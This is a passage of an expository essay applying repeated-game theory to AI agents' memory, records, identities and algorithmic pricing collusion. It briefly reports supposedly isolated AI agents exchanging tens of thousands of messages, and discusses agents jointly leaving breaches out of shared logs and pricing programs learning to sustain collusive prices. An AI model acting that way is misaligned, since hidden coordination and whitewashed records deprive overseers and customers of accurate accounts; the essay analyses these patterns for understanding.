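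In this example, the buyer's side owns the memory store and the counterpart cannot alter it. With consumer memory features, the person talking to the assistant controls what it remembers. A ChatGPT user can open a temporary chat that reads existing memories but does not create or update any. If a customer-service agent had the same kind of memory, a refund claimant could use a temporary chat to be recognised as a loyal customer without leaving a record of a doubtful claim. The claimant could also delete an unwelcome entry afterwards.

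Privacy rules also limit what Claude can save. It never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers or criminal history to memory, even if the user asks. There are good reasons for these rules, but they exclude some information that a cautious trader would want to note about a stranger.

### Sessions as generations

The *dynastic repeated game*, a model from economics, fits a chain of sessions that don't remember earlier ones quite well. Each player lives for one round and then hands over to a successor. Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff (2006), in *A "Super" Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games*, assume that players care about their successors exactly as a long-lived player cares about its own future. A player gives weight 1 − δ to its own payoff, (1 − δ)δ to that of its immediate successor, (1 − δ)δ² to that of the next one, and so on. For AI agents, a player would be a single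 session, and a dynasty would be all the sessions that act for one company.

If every newcomer can see the full history, this game has the same equilibria as the ordinary repeated game. By the one-shot deviation principle, a strategy is a best reply at every point in a repeated game if the player never gains by departing from it for one round and then returning to it. A player who lives for one round faces the same choice, since it controls only its own move and takes its successors' behaviour as given. Ending the session after every deal therefore doesn't change the equilibria, provided that the next session has the complete log and the same goals.

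In one version of the model, newcomers see nothing of the past and each has only a private note from its predecessor. Players act, see what the others did, write a note to their own successor and leave. Anderlini and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the ordinary repeated game remains an equilibrium in this version, at any discount factor, with players who write down exactly what happened.

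Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, illustrates why an honest note can help an agent's successor. Suppose B defects in some round. If A writes "B defected" and B writes "I defected", both successors defect and earn 1 each. If B wrote "all is well" while A's note stayed accurate, B's successor would earn 0 by cooperating while A's successor defected. A would hurt its own successor in the same way if it hid the defection and B's note was accurate.

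The successor also has to believe the note. A note reporting a thousand defections in a row could be true, or the last writer could have made one mistake. Honest notes work in every case only if the players regard a single miswritten note as infinitely less likely than any number of mistaken actions. A later paper, *Social Memory, Evidence, and Conflict* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2009), describes this assumption as far from natural.

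It looks even less natural for a language model that compresses long transcripts, since such a model presumably makes errors at some ordinary rate. A successor that reads "this seller has cheated us nine times" might reasonably doubt the note. The theorem shows that honest notes can replace memory among players who hold the right beliefs about errors. Whether sessions of a real agent would hold those beliefs is an empirical question.

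### When a successor misreads the note

Private notes also make new outcomes possible, including some that are very bad for the players. Anderlini and colleagues find that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs, even below the minmax level, if there are at least three dynasties in games like the prisoner's dilemma, or at least four in a wider class of games. Their constructions use random draws that all players can see.

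The 2009 paper has a version with only two dynasties, which makes the mechanism easier to follow. Two countries can each cooperate (C), try to dominate the other (D) or wage war (W), with these payoffs, A's first:

| | B plays C | B plays D | B plays W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays C | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −25, 1 |
| A plays D | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | −8, −5 |
| A plays W | 1, −25 | −5, −8 | −10, −10 |

A country that always plays D gets at least −8 per round, so no equilibrium of the ordinary repeated game can give it less. But with private notes, the two countries can fight for nine rounds out of every ten and cooperate in the tenth, for an average of −8.8. They can also cooperate less often, which pushes the average towards −10.

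Suppose A's current leader refuses to fight and plays D in a war round, which gains A 2 points. B then punishes A by playing D in each of the next several peace rounds while A cooperates, and A loses 3 points each time. If the punishment lasts long enough and the leader cares enough about later generations, these losses outweigh the gain.

In an ordinary repeated game this threat would fail, because once a full punishment had begun, A could refuse to fight again in the next war round without further punishment, and would keep refusing. In the dynastic game, A's next leader receives a note that B is punishing A, but takes it for a mistake and assumes that nothing has happened. So this leader keeps fighting to avoid a punishment that is already under way. When the peace round comes, A's leader cooperates, B's leader plays D, and A's leader realises that the note was true. But this leader cannot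 pass the discovery on, because the next one will also take the note for a mistake.

In the 2006 model, a note can contain the entire history of play. Even so, no note helps, because the equilibrium includes how the successor interprets notes, and the successor interprets an honest warning as an error.

Anderlini and colleagues call the condition that fails in such cases *inter-generational agreement*. It has two parts. First, nothing players see during their round changes their minds about which notes the others started with. Second, a player's belief at the end of a round about the notes the others are sending matches the successor's belief at the start of the next round about the notes the others received. In the war example, A's leader changes its mind during the peace round and then cannot hand the corrected belief to the next leader, so both parts fail.

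When both parts of the condition hold, any resulting payoffs could also have arisen in the ordinary repeated game. The first generation has correct beliefs because nothing has happened yet, and the second part of the condition ensures that these beliefs are passed on. The first part makes players interpret an unexpected move as a real deviation, not as a sign that somebody received a different note. Together, the two parts keep each generation's beliefs correct, so the notes serve as memory.

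Two companies' agents could presumably come to disagree in a similar way about an unpaid debt, even when both have recorded it. If each new session of the seller's agent dismisses its own note as an error, the buyer will keep punishing a seller that never learns why. This is only a conjecture about actual agents. The theory proves that such a pattern can sustain itself among rational players, but not that any players would end up in it.

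Harsh punishments based on misread notes can also help sustain cooperation, because they can be a stronger deterrent. Anderlini and colleagues give examples in which dynasties sustain cooperation at a lower discount factor than players need in the ordinary repeated game. They do not know how general this is.

### Logs and receipts

Besides its agents' notes, a company may have delivery receipts, payment records and server logs to rely on. The 2009 paper adds evidence of this kind to the war game. After each round, a public signal indicates which of the nine combinations of actions the countries chose, and every later leader can read it. The signal is correct with probability (1 + 8γ)/9, where γ measures its precision.

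The war equilibrium survives for every γ below 1. Even at γ = 0.99, when the record is right in about 99 rounds out of 100, the leaders ignore it, because the theory treats human mistakes as vanishingly rare while the record is wrong with a small but fixed probability. When a note and the record disagree, a leader therefore always thinks the record is more likely to be wrong. Real agents' mistakes are not vanishingly rare, so a sensible agent would give considerable weight to a record this accurate. For agents, the result is probably best read as a warning that a session may still trust its notes over a good log.

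The war equilibrium disappears at γ = 1, because every leader can then see exactly what the other side's last leader saw and work out what note that leader must have written. A private note no longer changes anyone's beliefs about what the other side will do, and neither country's payoff can fall below its minmax level.

Giving the note-writers less information can have the same effect. In a variant of the model, leaders see only the imperfect public signal, not the other country's current action. In any equilibrium without randomised choices, the notes then make no difference to payoffs, and both countries are again safe from payoffs below minmax. Notes can override the record in the original model because their writers saw the other country's action, which the record may have missed.

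Some evidence from human experiments points in the same direction. Anderlini and colleagues cite laboratory games in which one generation of participants advised the next. Word of mouth did more to sustain conventions, good or bad, than access to the historical record. In related experiments by John Duffy and Nick Feltovich, word of mouth often led to worse results than observing history alone. Researchers could easily test whether language-model agents also rely more on a predecessor's advice than on a log.

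### Whitewashing and cover-ups

So far each note has gone only to the writer's own successor. If the next generation can read everyone's reports, writers may want to mislead the other side as well. Anderlini and Lagunoff (2005), in *Communication in dynastic repeated games*, find that the order of writing is crucial. If everyone reports at the same time and writing itself doesn't lower their payoffs, suitable rules for using the reports sustain the same payoffs as direct memory. With three or more players, this works because successors can compare the reports, and a lone liar's report contradicts the others.

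If players report one after another, they have strong incentives to "whitewash" the past. Under grim trigger, an honest report of one defection leaves both dynasties with 1 point per round, while a clean report returns them to 3. If the first writer leaves out the defection, the second has little reason to mention it. A player who expects a whitewash can therefore defect without being punished. Anderlini and Lagunoff find that only a "neutral historian", a player who checks the other reports and has no stake in the result, can prevent this. If players also prefer not to write, even so slightly that it matters only when they are otherwise indifferent, only the equilibria of the stage game remain, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that everybody defects.

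For software, a developer can easily solve this last problem by requiring a report at the end of every session. Whitewashing is harder to rule out. If two agents keep a joint log of their dealings, and both know that recording a breach will end a profitable relationship, both have a reason to leave it out. A payment provider that records transfers automatically could serve as the neutral historian, since it earns the same fee whatever the log contains.

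Anderlini and Lagunoff also consider a case in which past play leaves evidence that the current generation can hide only if all its members agree to. The payoffs that can still be sustained are then the "weakly renegotiation-proof" payoffs of the ordinary repeated game. In a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium, the players never reach a point where all of them would do better by behaving as if a different history had occurred. Grim trigger does not meet this condition, because after a defection both players would prefer to act as if it had not happened.

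A punishment that benefits the victim passes this test. Suppose that after A defects, A has to cooperate for one round while B defects, and then both return to cooperation. B earns 5 in that round instead of 3, so B will refuse to hide the evidence. The threat deters A when δ ≥ 2/3, as tit-for-tat does, because the punishment is the same: one round with a payoff of 0. A is also willing to accept the punishment when δ ≥ 1/3, because accepting it yields 0 now and 3 in the next round, while defecting again yields 1 now and 0 in the next round.

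Likewise, both agents in the missing-parts example may prefer to forget the short delivery if the penalty is that their companies lose a good trading relationship. But if the penalty is 20 free parts on the next order, the buyer's agent has a good reason to keep the record.

### Shared aims and honest notes

The dynastic model assumes that each player values its successors' payoffs. This may be easier to arrange for AI sessions than for human generations, since a developer can run the same model with the same standing instructions every time. But a session's aims also depend on what its user asks for. An agent told to get the lowest price on today's order has no reason to pass up a cheap offer to punish a supplier, or to write a careful note for a session it will never see. The company may also switch to another model, which could interpret the old notes differently. Applying these theorems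 to AI agents therefore requires assuming that the model and its instructions lead each session to weigh later sessions' results like its own, and the theorems provide no evidence for that assumption.

Notes are plausibly honest when their writer and reader want the same thing and nobody else can change the text. The memory tool can meet this condition if the developer restricts access to the files. The consumer products generally do not, because users can rewrite what Claude remembers about them. On Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic does not log individual members' edits. Anthropic is also testing a way to import memories from other AI services, which would let users add records of events that Claude never observed. Anderlini and colleagues do not study games in which a rival can edit a dynasty's notes.

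In the model, every successor also reads the note before acting. The memory tool comes close to this, but a system that selects memories by relevance may leave out the decisive one. The model replaces both sides after every round. Anderlini and colleagues expect similar results if all players leave together at random times, but an AI session often faces a person or a company that stays and remembers everything. The theory therefore mostly doesn't cover an agent with notes facing a counterpart with a full memory.

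A developer can make the notes easier to trust by having the agent attach its evidence. An entry with the order number, delivery receipt and date lets the agent check in a later session whether the breach happened. This evidence helps only if the agent can tell that the seller in the new session is the one that sent 80 parts.

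## Must an agent recognise whom it is dealing with?

A lasting record that someone defected doesn't allow an agent to reciprocate towards the right party unless it can also recognise that party. Suppose the buyer's agent has accurately noted that a seller delivered only 80 of 100 parts, but the marketplace has twenty sellers and none of them shows a name. If the agent refuses to deal with the next seller it meets, it has a one in twenty chance of refusing the cheat. At a discount factor of 0.9, the cheat therefore expects to lose 300 × 0.9/20, or 13.50, after gaining 140. The other nineteen times out of twenty, an honest seller loses the order.

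Players can get round this by punishing whoever they meet next and relying on the punishment to spread, or by looking up a stranger's past conduct in a shared record.

### Punishing whoever comes next

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only its own experience. In the standard version, players meet in random pairs every round and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player cooperates until it sees a defection, then defects against everyone from then on. The number of defectors can therefore double each round until defection reaches the player who started it, a process economists call *contagion*.

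The original defector keeps earning 5 from partners who still cooperate, so the threat works only if defection spreads back to it soon enough. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players need a discount factor of at least 1/2, as under ordinary grim trigger. Four players need about 0.69. In larger groups, the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, which puts the threshold near 0.93 for a thousand players and 0.965 for a million. The threshold rises slowly because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the population. In an infinite population, defection would never spread back to the original defector in time.

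A very patient player who has just seen a defection may prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the contagion down. Kandori's construction avoided this only under a strong restriction on the payoffs. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, removed the restriction by making the punishment milder. Defecting is more attractive when more of the others already defect, so if the punishment is just severe enough to stop a player from starting a contagion, a player who has already seen one will want to join in. One way to soften the punishment is to use a public random draw that occasionally signals everyone to return to cooperation.

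Ellison's restarts also help with errors. In the simplest version, a single mistaken defection eventually ends cooperation for everybody. With restarts, the damage is temporary, and cooperation remains nearly complete if mistakes are rare enough across the whole population. If each of 1,000 agents mistakenly defects once in 1,000 rounds on average, 63 per cent of rounds contain at least one mistake, and a new contagion will often start as soon as the last one ends.

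A few players who always defect do even more harm. In his survey *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) describes a theorem he proved with Takuo Sugaya. It assumes that each player has a small, fixed probability of being a committed defector and that nobody can recognise anybody. In a large enough population, average payoffs then fall almost to the level of mutual defection, however patient the players are. If an ordinary player switches to permanent defection, the others see what they would have seen with one more committed defector. They can hardly react to such a small difference, so the switch goes almost unpunished.

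Recognising partners is enough to sustain cooperation if the same pairs meet often, because each pair can then play grim trigger separately. It does not help much if any two players rarely meet. A player sees one partner's move per round, so keeping track of a thousand others takes roughly a thousand rounds, and a punishment that distant deters few players. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that gossip can solve this problem. If partners tell each other what they know about everyone else before they play, news of a cheat spreads much faster than it would through the cheat's own encounters.

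### What a shared record has to contain

A central record can replace gossip. When two strangers meet, each looks up the other's record and uses it to decide how to treat them. The obvious design, which tracks what each player has done (for instance, by counting its defections), fails in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

A player gains 2 points now by defecting against a cooperator. To deter this, a new defection on the player's record must make it lose at least 2 points later. But players also have to punish partners with bad records, which means defecting against someone who is about to defect too. Cooperating with such a partner loses only 1 point now and avoids the later loss of at least 2. A player who cares about its record will therefore cooperate, and the partner will go unpunished.

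Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) prove a limit on cooperation in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, where players see only a record of their partner's own past actions. However complete that record is, if the gain from defecting is at least as large against a cooperator as against a defector, the only strict equilibrium is for everyone always to defect. In a strict equilibrium, every player would do worse by changing its behaviour. There are also cooperative equilibria in which players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but these seem fragile because nobody has a reason to keep to them.

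Own-action records can work if cooperating with a defector does enough harm to the cooperator. Suppose a player gets 4 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and −4 for cooperating with a defector. Defecting then gains 1 point against a cooperator and 5 against a defector, so a later penalty between these amounts can deter players from cheating cooperators without deterring them from punishing defectors. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) studies a rule under which two players cooperate if both have fewer than K defections on record. K has to be large enough to forgive honest mistakes, but a large K also lets players with clean records defect several times without losing their partners' cooperation. With these payoffs, long lives and few errors, the rule can keep at most about 71 per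 cent of the population cooperating.

The record becomes much more useful if it also includes how the partner behaved. At the original payoffs, one rule that works marks a player as bad only for defecting against someone who cooperated. Two players cooperate if both are in good standing and defect otherwise. Punishing a bad partner leaves the punisher's record clean because both of them defect, so the punisher has no reason not to punish. A player who cheats a good partner loses as much as under grim trigger, so the threat again deters cheating when δ is at least 1/2.

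Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, prove a general version for records that show a player's own actions and what its partners did to it. If players live long and errors are rare, such records can support any action that, when everyone takes it, gives everyone more than the minmax payoff. Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1995) had proved a folk theorem for a richer kind of record, a status that can also depend on the partner's status. Their model did not allow for errors, as Fudenberg and Wolitzky point out in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement*.

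So an entry such as "defected three times" in an AI agent's log may not be enough. The log should also show whether the other party had kept its side of those deals.

This matters less when agents can refuse to deal. Clark and colleagues show that records of each player's own actions are enough if players have a way to punish that they would not be tempted to use against a cooperative partner. Refusing to deal is such a punishment in the parts market, because a buyer gains nothing by turning away a seller it expects to deliver. Nobody has to ask whether a refusal was justified, so "short deliveries: 1" on the seller's record is enough.

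More detail can also make a record worse. Wolitzky describes a model by V. Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas in which lenders see exactly what a borrower did in each of the last T periods. A lender who sees a default in the oldest of those periods knows the default is about to drop off the record, and lends anyway. This in effect makes the record one period shorter. The same reasoning then applies to the next-oldest period, and so on until lending collapses, as cooperation does when players know which round is the last. Lending recovers if the record shows only whether the borrower defaulted at any time in the last T periods, because a lender then cannot tell which defaults are about to expire.

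### Who writes the record?

So far the records have been accurate apart from random errors. Clark and colleagues find that if players can keep an interaction off their record, always defecting is again the only strict equilibrium in their model. If players can invent interactions that went well, they should not be rewarded for a long list of good deeds. Counting defections is safer, since no player wants to add false defections to their own record.

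*Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) lets players choose whether to disclose each new entry in their records. A player can always hide a new entry and show the old record again, so no new entry can leave its owner worse off. This rules out the usual punishment of lowering someone's standing. Some cooperation can survive, but none of the strict cooperative equilibria from Clark and colleagues' model do.

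Letting the other side write the entries creates different problems, including retaliation. On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other, and a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. Wolitzky cites a study of transactions from 2006 and 2007 in which sellers often rated buyers soon after buyers rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. In 2008, eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers negative ratings. Two companies' agents that rate each other after every deal would have the same reason not to report a breach.

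Shared records can also arise without anyone planning them. The AI evaluation organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that supposedly isolated AI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in July 2026.

### Why free names cost everyone

A bad record does not deter a player who can drop it. If strangers trust newcomers as much as they trust established players, a cheat can defect, take a new name and earn 5 again in the next round. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses how this affects a community where new names are free and everyone can see what each name has done.

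In their model, a fixed share of players leaves each round and newcomers replace them. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players in good standing, who sometimes defect against them. An established player who cheats has to start again under a new name and accept those defections again, so cheating no longer leaves the player better off.

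Established players also defect against honest newcomers, since nobody can distinguish them from cheats with new names. Honest newcomers recover part of this loss later, when they are established and defect against newcomers themselves. But in each such defection, the two players earn 1 point in total instead of 2, and nobody recovers the lost point. The average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave each round, and to about 0.86 if a quarter leave.

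Distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would be less wasteful, but in a large population with occasional mistakes, almost every round contains a defection. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can then do noticeably better than dues, because established players must always have more to look forward to than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again as newcomers themselves.

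An entry fee can replace the dues, and returning the money to the players would avoid most of the waste. But a fee high enough to deter a rich player may keep a poor one out. For AI agents, a fee that deters a large company could exclude a small one.

Friedman and Resnick prefer a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*, which each person can get only once for a given marketplace or forum. An intermediary checks who is applying but need not learn which identifier the person will use. Friedman and Resnick compare the procedure to a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The applicant encloses a letter with the chosen identifier and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that signature and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. Cryptography can do the same with digital keys. Anyone who refuses to use such an identifier reveals that they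 want to keep the option of disappearing, so others can reasonably distrust them.

### Which agent does the record belong to?

A company can start, rename or copy a software agent at almost no cost. If it gives every session a new name, each session begins as a newcomer and has to earn trust again. Such an agent may have perfect notes about its counterparts and still be unable to benefit from its own good conduct.

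Suppose 1,000 copies of the seller's agent share a name and a record, and one short delivery costs all of them their next order. A single copy that cheats gains 140 and puts 300,000 of the company's business at risk. But the company could have all the copies cheat at once, before any complaint reaches the record, and gain 140,000 while risking the same 300,000. The ratio of gain to loss is then the same as for one seller with one customer. Wolitzky describes a similar result by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston, who found that meeting in many identical markets does not by itself make it easier for firms to collude.

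What an agent can respond to depends on which identifier its counterpart presents:

| Identifier | What an agent can condition on | How a cheat can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Account name | Past conduct under that name | Open another account |
| Digital signature on each request | Past conduct of whoever holds the key | Create a new key |
| Verified company name | Conduct of all the company's agents | Trade through another company |
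| Once-in-a-lifetime identifier | One owner's conduct in one marketplace | Borrow or buy someone else's identifier |
| Model name and version | How that model usually behaves | Nothing to escape, since many unrelated users share the model |

A protocol for messages between agents could carry any of these identifiers, and a reputation registry could attach ratings to them. Neither makes a name hard to replace. Signatures are very good at preventing one agent from impersonating another, but an agent that has cheated can switch to a new key and still produce valid signatures.

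An account name also does not reveal who or what operates the account. *The Lobster Tank* is an informal analysis of 41,068 accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It notes that the data generally cannot show whether an account belongs to an autonomous AI, a person running a script or a person typing.

Even an honest company with a permanent identifier will replace its agent's model from time to time. Whether the agent is still "the same" depends on what its record is for. Friedman and Resnick distinguish reputations that motivate good behaviour from reputations that signal skill. A record can motivate good behaviour only if it stays with whoever gains from cheating and can prevent it, usually the company that runs the agent. If an update wiped the record, it would have the same effect as a new name, and a company could cheat and then update to escape its record. Buyers should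 therefore still hold the seller to its debt of 20 parts after it changes models.

The old record is a less reliable guide to future behaviour after the update. A new model may make different mistakes, and so may the old model with new instructions. A buyer might reasonably place smaller orders until it has seen how the new version behaves, even if the old one never missed a delivery. But the buyer must first know that something has changed, and a company that signs with the same key before and after the update doesn't reveal this.

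## Can posted prices serve as the memory of a pricing algorithm?

In many markets, public prices such as those on petrol station signs and online listings show which seller cut its price, so a pricing program may not need to keep its own record. Most research on whether such programs learn to punish price cuts uses Q-learning.

### What a Q-learner does in each round

Suppose 60 customers buy from the cheaper of two shops, and split evenly between them if the prices are equal. Each shop can charge 4 or 2.50 and has no costs. Each earns 120 per round if both charge 4, and 75 if both charge 2.50. If one shop undercuts the other, it earns 150 and its rival earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 4 means cooperating.

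At the start of a round, each shop's program reads the *state*, meaning whatever information its designer lets it use. Here the state is the pair of prices from the last round, so there are four possible states. The program looks up in its table how much it expects each of the two prices to earn in the current state. It usually charges the one with the higher estimate, though it sometimes picks a price at random to gain experience. It then collects its profit and corrects the estimate for the price it charged:

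new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new state).

The learning rate α determines how far a single round can move an estimate, and δ is the discount factor. The last term accounts for the future, so a price that leads to a bad state gets a lower estimate.

For example, let α = 0.15 and δ = 0.9, and suppose both shops charged 4 last round. The program's estimates are 1,000 for charging 4 again and 1,100 for charging 2.50, so it undercuts and earns 150. The highest estimate in the new state is only 900, because the rival has usually responded to undercutting with a low price. The round was therefore worth 150 + 0.9 × 900 = 960, and the estimate for undercutting falls from 1,100 to 1,079. If the other estimates stay the same, the estimate for undercutting drops below 1,000 after eight such rounds, and the program stops undercutting without having been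 told that price cuts lead to punishment.

In this market, win-stay-lose-shift means charging 4 if both shops charged the same price last round, and 2.50 otherwise. An undercutter gains 30 this round and loses 45 in the next, so the threat deters undercutting when δ is at least 2/3. The similar rule "charge 4 only if both charged 4" is the memory-one version of grim trigger.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) used a Q-learner that had learned win-stay-lose-shift in a market with six prices. It charges the monopoly price of 4 if both sellers did so last round. If the rival undercuts, it drops its price to 1, and it returns to 4 once both sellers have charged 1.

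The rule fails if the program no longer receives the rival's price. A program whose only input is its own last price of 4 gets the same input whether the rival matched that price or undercut it, so it responds the same way to both, and the rival can take 150 in every round.

### Do the programs learn to punish?

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of Q-learners compete in a more realistic simulated market. The firms sell slightly different products, so the cheaper one gains customers but not all of them. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the firms choose simultaneously from fifteen prices between 1.43 and 1.97. They would charge about 1.47 if they met only once, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. The state is last round's pair of prices, which gives 225 states. Each program keeps an estimate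 for every price in every state, or 3,375 in total.

The programs start by choosing prices at random and gradually experiment less. In the main version, about two thirds of their choices are random after 100,000 rounds, but fewer than 2 per cent are after a million. A session ends when neither program's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured the *profit gain*, which is 0 per cent at the one-shot equilibrium and 100 per cent at the monopoly outcome. The profit gain averaged 85 per cent in the main version and between 70 and 90 per cent across a wide range of learning settings.

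To find out what kept these prices high, they forced one program to cut its price for a single round after learning had ended, then let both programs follow their learned rules. The rival responded by cutting its price, and prices gradually returned to their old level, usually within five to seven rounds. For instance, when both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 on average, whether the forced cut was large or small. The forced cut lowered the discounted profits of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average in these cases, and more than 95 per cent of cuts to the most profitable short-run price were unprofitable once discounted future profits were counted.

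After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further in the next round. If prices were simply returning to their long-run level, they would have risen. The deviating program also charged a low price as soon as its price was no longer forced, so its learned rule seems to have accounted for the coming punishment.

Grim trigger never appeared in these sessions. A program that experiments will eventually undercut by accident, and grim trigger would then trap both programs at low prices. The learned rules were far more forgiving. In 92 per cent of the sessions, prices returned to the long-run level from all 225 states.

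Punishment needs both a record of past prices and enough weight on future profits, and Calvano and colleagues also tested the programs without each. Without the record, the programs' profit gain was only slightly above what the coarse price grid would produce anyway, which is at most about 12 per cent. With the record but a discount factor of 0.35, the gain was 16 per cent. In this market, the programs needed both the record and some weight on future profits to keep prices high.

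High prices alone would not have established this, because a program that can see past prices may never use them to punish. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that Q-learners whose estimates all start at zero can settle on a high price because neither firm happened to try undercutting during the experimental phase, so they never learn that it is profitable. The same kind of accident can instead lead them to settle on the competitive price. Forcing one firm to cut its price can expose a high price reached this way, because the cut goes unpunished.

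### Does a longer record help?

The main version uses only one past round, but Calvano and colleagues point out that a rich set of prices may make up for a short memory, as in the one-round folk theorem of Barlo and colleagues. One of their many robustness checks used a longer memory. A longer record lets a program distinguish more histories but also gives it more to learn. With two past rounds and fifteen prices, each program must fill a table of 759,375 estimates, 225 times as many as before, and it still updates only one per round.

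Adding competitors enlarges the table in the same way. With four firms and a one-round memory, the table has the same 759,375 entries, and the profit gain was 56 per cent. Some of that drop comes from the extra competition, but the algorithms probably also had too little experience for such a large table. When Calvano and colleagues gave three firms more time to experiment, the profit gain rose from 64 to nearly 75 per cent.

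### Prices that still bind and prices that are only a record

In Calvano and colleagues' market, yesterday's prices don't affect today's sales. A program could ignore them except to find out whether its rival cheated. In a model by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole (1988), firms instead take turns setting prices, and each has to keep its price while the other moves. The rival's last price is therefore still its current price, and it directly affects what the firm about to move can earn.

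Economists call such information *payoff-relevant*. In a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, strategies may depend only on payoff-relevant information. This rules out tit-for-tat pricing in a simultaneous market with stable demand, because last round's prices don't affect current profits there. The firms can then only repeat an equilibrium of the one-shot game. Chica and colleagues note that strategies that use last round's prices go beyond Markov strategies in the way that punishment requires.

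If the firms take turns setting prices, high prices are possible even under the Markov restriction. Suppose all customers buy from the cheaper firm, total demand is 1 minus the price, and both firms charge the monopoly price of 1/2, earning 0.125 each. A firm that cuts its price to 1/3 earns 0.222 for one round. The rival can then take the whole market by charging 1/6. It has a reason to react even without a record of earlier prices, because it would sell nothing if it stayed at 1/2.

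Deleting an agent's records would not prevent this kind of reaction, since the agent needs to see current prices to do its job. If sellers set prices simultaneously, hiding yesterday's prices would remove the basis for punishment. Online markets are probably in between, because a listed price stays up until the seller changes it. But Calvano and colleagues doubt that a model with fixed turns describes pricing software well, because software can change a price very quickly.

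### When two programs remember different amounts

Timo Klein (2021) showed that Q-learners also reach high prices when they take turns and see only the rival's current price. Siegieda, in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, uses Klein's market, which is the one in the example above with seven possible prices from 0 to 1, and varies what one of the two programs can see. In one version it sees nothing. In another, which Siegieda calls two-period memory, it sees the rival's current price and its own last price. The other program always sees only the rival's price. Each pair played 500,000 rounds in 1,000 separate runs, which ended as follows:

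| Outcome | Both see the rival's price | One sees nothing | One also sees its own last price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 2/3 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Both charge 1/2 (monopoly) | 25.2% | 8.4% | 51.2% |
| Both charge 1/3 | 42.0% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| Both charge 1/6 | 0% | 74.2% | 0% |
| Prices cycle | 29.5% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Average price | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

Prices cycle less often in both unequal pairs, and Siegieda concludes from this that unequal memory stabilises collusion. That conclusion seems to fit the pair with a memoryless program poorly. Three quarters of its runs end at a price of 1/6, which is an equilibrium even if the firms meet only once, because the only lower price is zero and neither firm can gain by undercutting. In the reported results, this pair's prices are also well below those of the equal pair, although Siegieda's discussion ranks them higher. Prices fell considerably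 when one program could not observe the market, but about a quarter of the runs still ended at 1/3 or more.

The better-informed program also sees its own last price, which is no longer payoff-relevant when it moves because it is about to replace that price. This extra information is only a record of the past, yet it doubled the share of runs that ended at the monopoly price. This may be because it helps the program interpret a low price from its rival. When the rival charges 1/3, it has just undercut the program if the program's last price was 1/2, but it may be trying to end a price war if that price was 1/6.

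Siegieda did not force any deviations, so the runs do not show whether the program uses the information this way. They also cover only one price grid and one set of learning parameters, and in none of them do both programs have the longer memory.

### What yesterday's prices leave out

A low price may be a breach of an understanding between firms or a normal response to weak demand. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) studies Q-learners that set prices simultaneously in a market where demand is randomly weak or strong in each round. Each learner's state includes the current level of demand and last round's prices, but not last round's demand. A monopolist would charge 3 when demand is weak and 5 when it is strong.

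Patient programs (δ = 0.96) charged a single price at both levels of demand in 49 per cent of sessions, the most common result. That price averaged 2.66 and brought in 81 per cent of monopoly profits. In another 28 per cent, prices were higher when demand was strong, as standard theory predicts for patient firms. After Ye added the previous round's demand to the state, this second pattern rose to 57 per cent of sessions. Ye suggests that a single price is easier to learn when the programs have no record of which demand level went with which prices. But the programs with the larger state also experimented for longer, so the added memory may not explain the whole change.

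Forced price cuts were usually unprofitable under the single price. The smallest possible cut was profitable in 17 per cent of cases when demand was weak and in 31 per cent when it was strong. Prices stayed low for several rounds after a cut and then jumped back up, instead of recovering gradually.

At a discount factor of 0.76, the programs most often charged less when demand was strong, which makes sense because undercutting brings the largest immediate gain then. The price pair 0.50 and 0.50 was part of normal play in nearly all of these sessions, but it was also the natural punishment. A program that records only the last round's prices cannot tell from this pair whether a punishment is under way, so it soon goes back to normal pricing. Forced price cuts were profitable about 55 per cent of the time. Barlo and colleagues identified this ambiguity in games with few actions, where the last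 move has to carry too much information.

### Hiding the rival's price

A firm that cannot see its rival's price may still work it out from its own sales. In Calvano and colleagues' market, two firms that both charge 1.78 each sell to about 41 per cent of potential customers. If one cuts its price to 1.54, the other's share falls to 25 per cent. With fixed demand, no other rival price would produce that share, so a program that has its own price and sales data effectively has the rival's price too.

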